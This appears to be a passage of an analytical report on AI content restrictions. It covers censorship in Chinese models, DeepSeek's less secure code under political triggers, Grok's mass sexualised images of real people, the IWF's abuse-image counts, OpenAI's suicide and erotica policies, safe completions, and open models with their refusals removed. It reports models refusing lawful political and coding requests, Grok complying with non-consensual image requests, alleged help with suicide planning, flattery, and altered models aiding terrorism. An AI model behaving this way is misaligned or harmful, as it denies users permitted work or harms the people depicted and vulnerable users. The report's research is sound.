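Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while the foreign models refused at most 2.8%. DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time, and about 22% of its responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

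Pan and Xu think government regulation is probably an important cause of the Chinese models' behavior, though they caution that an observational study can't prove it. If the models behaved this way only because they learned from a censored web, they should be much more forthcoming in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. Lower overall quality also seems unlikely to be the full explanation, since the gap in refusals shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive questions.

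CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, has found a similar pattern. In December 2025 it reported that answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party talking points it tested in Chinese and 7% in English. In an earlier test, described in TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading talking points in 12% of Chinese answers and 5% of English ones, against 2% to 3% for American models. CAISI changed its questions between tests, so these figures don't show that Kimi is more censored than DeepSeek. CAISI is also not a neutral judge, as the US commerce secretary declared in its announcement of the DeepSeek results that "American AI dominates".

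The restrictions also affect answers to questions about other countries. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that, in an experiment with such questions, Kimi switched to Party messaging in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics such as human rights and ethnic minorities. DeepSeek did so in about a quarter. Sometimes the models didn't mention the country they were asked about.

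Much of this censorship seems to restrict the models' outputs without removing the underlying knowledge. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the American company CTGT had trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. The DeepSeek model's output stated that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, but the new model's output stated that there was. This comparison covered only one pair of models, and the new one may have learned the facts from other sources. None of these tests isolates the effect of filtering training data, which would require training a model with and without the sources that Chinese developers reject.

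### DeepSeek's insecure code

Political restrictions may also affect the code a model writes. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike gave 50 coding tasks to DeepSeek-R1 and varied irrelevant details about the customer. Serious vulnerabilities appeared in 19% of the programs when the prompt included no such details, and in 27.2% when it said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

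That is a relative increase of 43%, but the numbers are small. The researchers ran each task five times, so each description of the customer produced at most 250 programs, and the increase is from about 48 insecure programs to about 68. They tested 121 descriptions, and one or two would probably show an increase this large by chance. CrowdStrike also reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Those results are better evidence than the Tibet figure alone. A language model graded the code for vulnerabilities, and it was right on 91% of a sample that a person also graded.

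DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. It sometimes wrote a detailed plan for the program in its visible reasoning before refusing. The researchers ran the model themselves, without DeepSeek's app or any external filter, so the refusals must have come from the model's weights.

There are several possible explanations for the insecure code:

- **Sabotage.** VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* presents the results as a sign of how far DeepSeek is designed to suppress sensitive topics. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. One program for a Tibetan financial institution wasn't even valid code, which would make it a useless back door.
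- **Emergent misalignment.** CrowdStrike suggests that training on the Party line may have taught the model to associate these groups with bad things, and that this made it behave badly in general when they came up.
- **Partial refusal.** Training a model to refuse certain customers might also make its work for them worse when it doesn't refuse.
- **Ordinary associations.** The model may write simpler code for customers it associates with small or poor organisations, whatever their politics.

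Researchers could test the last explanation by using places as remote as Tibet but not politically sensitive in China, such as rural Bolivia. CrowdStrike's list included no such places. If CrowdStrike's own explanation is right, a rule about political speech has, probably unintentionally, made software less secure for some lawful users.

### A censor's toolkit

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that methods for making models safe are also methods for controlling information. The same filter can remove text about pathogens or about protests, depending on who chooses the topics. They cite a report that China's regulator makes companies prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions for their models to refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party. They also worry about control by companies, citing Elon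 Musk having Grok changed to reflect his own politics.

More precise methods could make censorship more attractive to governments. A crude filter makes a model worse at ordinary tasks, which gives a government some reason not to censor. If a developer can remove a few events from a model's knowledge without affecting anything else, that reason mostly disappears.

Filtering may work better for political censorship than for safety, since a filter too weak to stop a bioterrorist could still censor effectively. A biology filter has to withstand people who know what is missing and will retrain the model to get it back, whereas a political filter mostly has to keep people from coming across events they have never heard of and won't look for.

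Ball and Hackemann also claim that anyone who filters or manipulates public data can influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. The best evidence for this is *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It found that 3.1 million documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That is 1.64% of the Chinese documents, but about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matching documents were on known government or news sites, so a developer couldn't remove most of them by blocking those sites.

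Waight and colleagues then gave Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, additional pretraining on 6,400 scripted articles. Almost 80% of the time, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Commercial American models showed a similar bias. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that Claude Opus gave a more favourable answer in Chinese than in English 88.2% of the time. Waight and colleagues say that no single result is decisive, since each could have a more innocent explanation, but that state influence best explains all of them.

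This is good evidence that state propaganda on the web influences models through their training data, but weaker evidence that the gaps left by censorship do. The additional training used text the state had promoted, and nobody has run the equivalent experiment with text it has deleted. The problem also came from state control of newspapers and websites, not from a filter on AI training data. A company that filters its private corpus affects only its own models, unless it publishes the corpus or other developers train on its models' output. Public datasets are a bigger concern, because everyone who uses a filtered one inherits its gaps.

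One country's speech restrictions can also affect people elsewhere when models refuse requests. Osmonbekov describes tests by Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body, which sent requests for political criticism from Australia to ten models. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but fulfilled all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for political material, so developers can evidently avoid these refusals.

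Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue because they think it prevents serious harm. They also acknowledge the objection that governments have other ways to censor AI, such as banning foreign models. China can use a list of forbidden words without help from biosecurity researchers. Giving up weapons filters would therefore do little for dissidents and could make a catastrophe more likely.

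Filtering out weapons knowledge may be justified, even though censors can use the same method, if the filter's scope is narrow, its rules are public and outsiders can challenge it. "Methods for making a virus more transmissible" is a fairly narrow category, while "harming the national image" could cover almost any criticism. Publishing the removed documents would show attackers what to read, but a developer can publish the filter's categories and error rates and let independent auditors inspect a sample of the documents. If the auditors find that the filter removes too much, the developer should have to fix it before training the next model.

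China's standard is too broad, and it gives people no way to contest what a developer removes on political grounds. But its categories and thresholds are public, while most American companies don't publish theirs. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that recent technical reports tend to describe filtering in very general terms and that few developers release the code. American weapons filters are probably much narrower than China's political ones, but outsiders mostly have to rely on the companies' own accounts.

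## What happened when restrictions were loosened

When a company relaxes its rules, what happens next can show what the old rules had been preventing. The effect of the change is usually hard to isolate, because the company has often launched a new feature or model at about the same time.

### Grok's pictures of real people

xAI made Grok more permissive than its rivals on purpose. In August 2025 it introduced "Spicy Mode", a setting designed for sexual content, as TechSpot (2026) reported. In December it let people on X edit pictures by asking Grok in public. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok's account would post the result in the same thread.

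Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that this mattered because one public reply on X did what used to take four steps. Someone who wanted a fake sexual picture previously had to find a capable tool, upload a photograph of the target, generate the picture in private, and publish it somewhere else, and each step put some people off.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. The surge began when Musk, Grok's owner, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini and another of a rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. Grok's permissive design made the images possible, but the fourteenfold increase seems to have come mostly from Musk advertising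 what it could do.

At least four groups tried to estimate what share of Grok's pictures were sexual. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, published the earliest estimate in *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse, made the largest.

| Source | Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 images, 25 December to 1 January | Anyone in underwear, swimwear or similar | 53% |
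| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 20,000 images, 29 December to 8 January | Anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 50,041 conversations that produced an image, 19 February to 27 March | The user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied | About 3% |

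CCDH extrapolated its headline figure of three million from a sample. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH classed 12,995 of its 20,000 sampled images as sexualised and applied that share to a total of about 4.6 million. With a random sample that large, the margin of sampling error is only about 1% either way. The margin is wider for images of children. CCDH found 101 sexualised images that probably showed children and scaled this up to more than 23,000, but with sampling error alone the figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Bouchaud checked a different sample by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing, which would scale up to about 7,000.

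The definitions and the software cause more error than chance does. CCDH counted ordinary swimsuits as sexual, and none of the January estimates establishes how many of the people shown had consented. In Fontana's study, an AI model flagged 2,643 conversations as abusive, but a person who checked them all rejected 42%. If CCDH's AI-assisted analysis were wrong as often, its estimate of three million would fall to about 1.7 million. Conger and colleagues checked some of their results by hand and estimated 1.8 million for women alone, which they called conservative.

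The exact total is doubtful, but it was very large. Conger and colleagues compare it with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

### What X's limits achieved

On 8 January, X restricted image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers, and the number of images fell significantly. About a week later, X said the account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits didn't cover Grok's app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

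Fontana and colleagues collected all their data after these limits were introduced, and abusive requests still succeeded in about 3% of the conversations that produced an image. The difference between this figure and the 41% or 65% from January doesn't show that the limits worked, because the January studies counted any sexualised picture, while Fontana's team counted only those where a user had asked for a sexualised picture of a real person. Interest may also have faded without the limits. Fontana and colleagues say they can't tell whether abuse rose or fell, because they have no comparable earlier data.

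Even so, the limits probably reduced abuse in public threads a good deal. Fontana's team couldn't retrieve the pictures from another 1,436 conversations, but if all of those had been abusive, the rate would still have been under 6%. Their definition of abuse was also fairly broad, including requests to change someone's clothes or pose. Differences in definition alone can't easily explain a fall from 41% to under 6%.

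The paywall was also meant to make abusers easier to identify. Fortune (2026) quoted Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, who doubted this would work because people can give false details and use temporary payment methods. The later data supports him. Fontana's team traced the 1,526 confirmed cases to 839 users, and if the paywall was working, X had payment details for all of them. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the cases, so closing their accounts would have been one of the easiest safety measures available to X.

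In Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters asked Grok to alter pictures of people and warned it that the subjects didn't consent. According to the security company Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) in a second round five days later, a drop small enough to be chance. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts.

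This is the most useful comparison in the episode because those companies had similar technology, so xAI could have chosen to make Grok behave differently.

Many requests to Grok came from people who were scrolling through X and joined in with a craze, and probably no more than a small fraction of them would otherwise have looked for a specialist "nudify" app. Some users might have gone to one anyway, in which case Grok only moved their abuse, but nobody measured whether those apps lost customers. Grok's pictures also appeared under the target's own posts, where she and everyone she knew could see them, whereas a picture made in a private app stays private unless the user shares it.

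Outsiders still know little about private use. X refused to give Fontana's team data they had requested under EU law, and Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch.

### The legal response

Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations, and several countries banned Grok, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). The European Commission began a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Ofcom (2026), the British regulator, published an update on its Grok investigation in October.

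In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 had already made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. The Act also requires platforms to remove these images when a victim complains, but it gave them a year to prepare, so this duty did not yet apply in January 2026. The Act covers publishing the images and does not regulate the tools used to make them.

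In 2025, Britain made it a crime to create or request an explicit deepfake of an adult, but ministers did not bring the offence into force until shortly after Grok's pictures spread. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 then made it an offence to supply AI software for creating fake nudes, as Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) explains. The Act also requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report, and executives who defy a removal order from Ofcom can go to prison. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against illegal intimate images.

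The European Parliament and the EU member states' governments both backed expanding the AI Act's prohibitions to cover AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

A ban on nudification tools works best against apps that do nothing else. Grok also checks facts and draws cartoons, so a prosecutor might struggle to show that xAI supplied it for making fake nudes. For general-purpose products, duties to prevent and remove such images are probably more useful, but removal duties need enforcement. In an earlier audit that Fontana and colleagues cite, researchers reported some images to X as non-consensual nudity and others as breaches of copyright. X removed none of the first group within three weeks, but promptly removed the second.

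The best study of whether such laws reduce abuse has discouraging results. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked at what happened after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025 and Mr. Deepfakes shut down a week later. They followed three other sites for 48 weeks. For each site, they used posts about other kinds of pornography to estimate how much fake material people would have posted without either event.

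Activity around fakes rose above that estimate on all three sites. The researchers think users moved to those sites, and they found no sign that anyone was removing the fakes.

That is good evidence against a quick deterrent effect, but weaker evidence that the law or the closure caused the increase. Posting on one site had begun to rise before either event. Image generators were improving throughout 2025, which would have increased the number of fakes without affecting other pornography. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of better tools from that of displaced users. The study also ended in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to remove anything.

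*It Takes a Forum* (2026) suggests regulating the businesses these communities depend on, such as payment processors, file-sharing services and sites that host models. It also warns that overly strict rules can do unintended damage, citing online age checks as an example.

### What the Internet Watch Foundation's counts track

The number of AI-made child abuse images is a poor measure of how well the rules are working, though people often use it as one. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) publishes the most careful counts, and they show why the measure is unreliable.

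The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic images and videos in 2025. Its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that this was 14% more than the year before, so the 2024 total must have been about 7,040, nearly all of it still images.

| Period | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 7,030 | 13 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
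| First half of 2026 | 6,310 | Not included in the count |

Still images therefore fell by about a third in 2025, in a year when the overall total reached a record. Then they rose sharply. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reported that analysts found 6,310 in the first six months of 2026, which is 40% more than in all of 2025. (Pandey's figure for 2025 is 4,512, slightly lower than the one in the table.)

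No change in law or company policy explains why the monthly rate of still images fell by a third and then more than doubled. Better tools are a much more likely reason for the rise in videos, since convincing AI video was rare before 2025. Availability matters too, as the charity reports that single applications now do what used to take several tools and some technical skill, and that some sites sell subscriptions to models of particular children.

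The counts also depend on where and when analysts look. In December 2025 they found 202 models on one dark-web forum. Finding a forum like that in January instead of December could noticeably change a year's figures.

As AI images become more realistic, fewer of them may be identified. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* explains that analysts used to recognise AI images by their polished look, but in 2025 many looked grainy and ordinary. Sometimes an analyst knows a picture is synthetic only because she recognises the child and knows the event never happened. A convincing picture of an unknown child may be counted as a photograph. AI images made up 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the charity recorded in 2025, and the true share could be higher.

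Reports from victims don't depend on what analysts search for. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) gives figures from Report Remove, a service that helps British children get sexual images of themselves taken down. Children made 420 reports about images they believed were faked in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of the fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software, and more children may have heard of the service. Still, two quite different counts rose at the same time, so the abuse itself is probably growing.

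These numbers don't show whether Grok contributed to this growth. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that the IWF found people had used Grok's app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, but the IWF's totals aren't broken down by tool. Counts like NCMEC's aren't either, and they are also distorted by companies searching their training data.

### OpenAI's plan for adult content

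Sexual writing for adults is a different case because it need not depict real people. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults starting in December. He explained that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive to protect people with mental health problems, that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for everyone else, and that the company now had better ways to protect vulnerable people.

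Critics, including some of OpenAI's own advisers, worried that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would get through the age checks. According to press reports in early 2026, OpenAI's age-prediction system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, which would have given them access. OpenAI postponed the launch to early 2026 and in March shelved it indefinitely.

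OpenAI shelved its plan before launch, so there are no results to study. The argument for the plan resembles Pfefferkorn's, that people who want sexual content will find it somewhere and a mainstream company may be more careful than the alternatives. The objections are mostly about dependence and children. OpenAI could have tested some of this by opening the feature to a random sample of verified adults and comparing their wellbeing and use of other services with those of adults still waiting. Such an experiment would have been ethical, unlike one involving abuse images, but it wouldn't have measured the effects on minors who got through, who were the main worry.

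### Conversations about suicide

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, are suing OpenAI. They allege that the company loosened ChatGPT's rules on suicide twice in the year before his death. They say OpenAI originally instructed ChatGPT to refuse to discuss suicide. In May 2024, according to the parents, the company instructed it to continue the conversation and let the user feel heard. In February 2025, they say, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off the list of prohibited subjects and put them under a general instruction to take care in risky situations. The parents allege that ChatGPT then kept their son talking and helped him plan his death. Other families have since brought similar cases.

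OpenAI denies causing his death. It argued in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk long before he used it, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms by bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI's published rules still prohibited the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm.

The rule change is on the public record and the logs show what ChatGPT wrote, but neither can show what would have happened under the old rule. A refusal might have ended a dangerous conversation, or it might have left a frightened teenager with nobody to talk to. People who work in suicide prevention generally advise listening rather than changing the subject. So there was a reasonable safety argument for OpenAI's change, provided the model could carry it out.

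ChatGPT may have failed to follow the rule, which could have done the damage whichever version was in force. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can weaken over long ones, as the effects of safety training fade. Other things had changed too. GPT-4o was prone to flattering its users, and ChatGPT had become better at remembering earlier conversations.

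Statistics also can't show whether the looser rule caused deaths. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With roughly 800 million users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. In a group that large, some people will die whatever the chatbot tells them, so a death after such a conversation doesn't by itself show that the rule caused it. If the rule did cause the death of one in 100,000 of them, 12 people would die. Nobody could detect a change that small in national suicide figures, and there is no comparison group because OpenAI applied the rule to everyone at once.

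OpenAI did report that it can improve these conversations without going back to refusals. On a set of conversations about suicide and self-harm, an October 2025 update to GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. A 9% failure rate is high for this subject, although OpenAI chose these conversations because they were hard.

### Safe completions

OpenAI has also relaxed refusals specifically to make its models safer. Until 2025, it mainly trained them to answer a request fully if it seemed acceptable and refuse it otherwise. This works badly for dual-use knowledge. A question about how a toxin affects nerves could come from a student or a poisoner. If the model can't distinguish them, it has to either refuse the student or give the poisoner a complete answer.

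With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI switched to "safe completions", which means judging the answer and not the request. In simplified form, the reward for an answer during training is

reward = *h* × *s*

where *h* is how helpful the answer is and *s* is how safe it is, each from 0 to 1. The scores below are invented, for a question that could be dangerous if answered in full.

| Answer | *h* | *s* | Reward |
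|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General explanation without the dangerous steps | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Because the safety and helpfulness scores are multiplied, a dangerous answer scores zero however helpful it is. A refusal is safe but scores low, so the model learns to give the most helpful answer that stays within the limits.

OpenAI compared GPT-5, which was trained to give safe completions, with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. GPT-5 was better than o3 in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method. OpenAI also trained two versions of the same model, one with each method. It reported that safe completions made answers to dual-use questions both safer and more helpful. When models trained this way did give unsafe answers, those answers tended to be less dangerous than the unsafe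 answers from models trained to refuse. This makes sense, because a model trained to keep its answers safe will usually leave out the worst details even when it misjudges the request.

OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they score each answer separately. They don't cover an attacker who patiently collects several harmless-looking general explanations and combines them. A model that refuses the whole subject would give that attacker less, but it would also give a nursing student nothing, and the old method never reliably refused people who could phrase a question well.

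### Open models with their refusals removed

In 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, which works to keep terrorists from exploiting the internet, tested 27 models in a pilot benchmark, including two open-weight models whose refusals had been removed. It gave the models requests for help with terrorism, one at a time and without trying to trick them.

The models fully refused 57% of the requests overall. The two altered versions complied with 89% and 100%, far more than models that still had their safety training. Those models complied more often when the user gave an innocent-sounding reason, and some warned that a request was dangerous and then answered it anyway.

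This is strong evidence that removing refusals works, which few people doubted. How much harm it adds is a separate question, for several reasons:

- A willing model may be wrong. Removing refusals can damage a model's other abilities, and confident nonsense is no help to an attacker.
- The person may have been able to find the same information elsewhere. Tech Against Terrorism tried to allow for this by comparing answers with what a competent person could find through web searches. It judged that about a third of all responses gave real help beyond that.
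- Good information may still not lead to an attack. The benchmark graded text, and didn't test whether anyone could do more with the text than without it.

The organisation also keeps a list of more than 30 real plots or attacks in which someone used AI as an assistant. Together they caused over 70 deaths. These cases are a good reason to take the problem seriously, but they don't establish that the AI made the difference or that the attackers used altered models. A randomised trial with volunteers, like the one suggested for data filters, would be a stronger test.

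Tech Against Terrorism doesn't oppose open models, but it wants developers to try removing a model's refusals before they publish its weights, and to report what happens. This test would take few resources, and developers would at least know what they are about to release.

### Where loosening has clearly done harm

There is good evidence of harm from one kind of loosening, letting people make sexual pictures of real people easily, publicly and at scale. The Grok episode had no proper control group, but one is hardly needed to show that harm occurred, because the picture itself humiliates its subject and there is no long chain of later decisions to trace. Rival products also refused the same requests. Reasonable people can disagree about whether there were one million or three million such pictures.

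There is little evidence on whether AI became more or less harmful when restrictions were loosened on erotica involving fictional adults, or when OpenAI changed its rules on suicide. The possible harm is much worse with suicide, and the old rule may also have harmed people. Altered open models are clearly more likely to help terrorists, and for the most dangerous subjects that may be reason enough for caution before a release that can't be reversed. But nobody has measured how many attacks these models make possible. Safe completions, a looser rule, did better on safety tests than the stricter rule they replaced.
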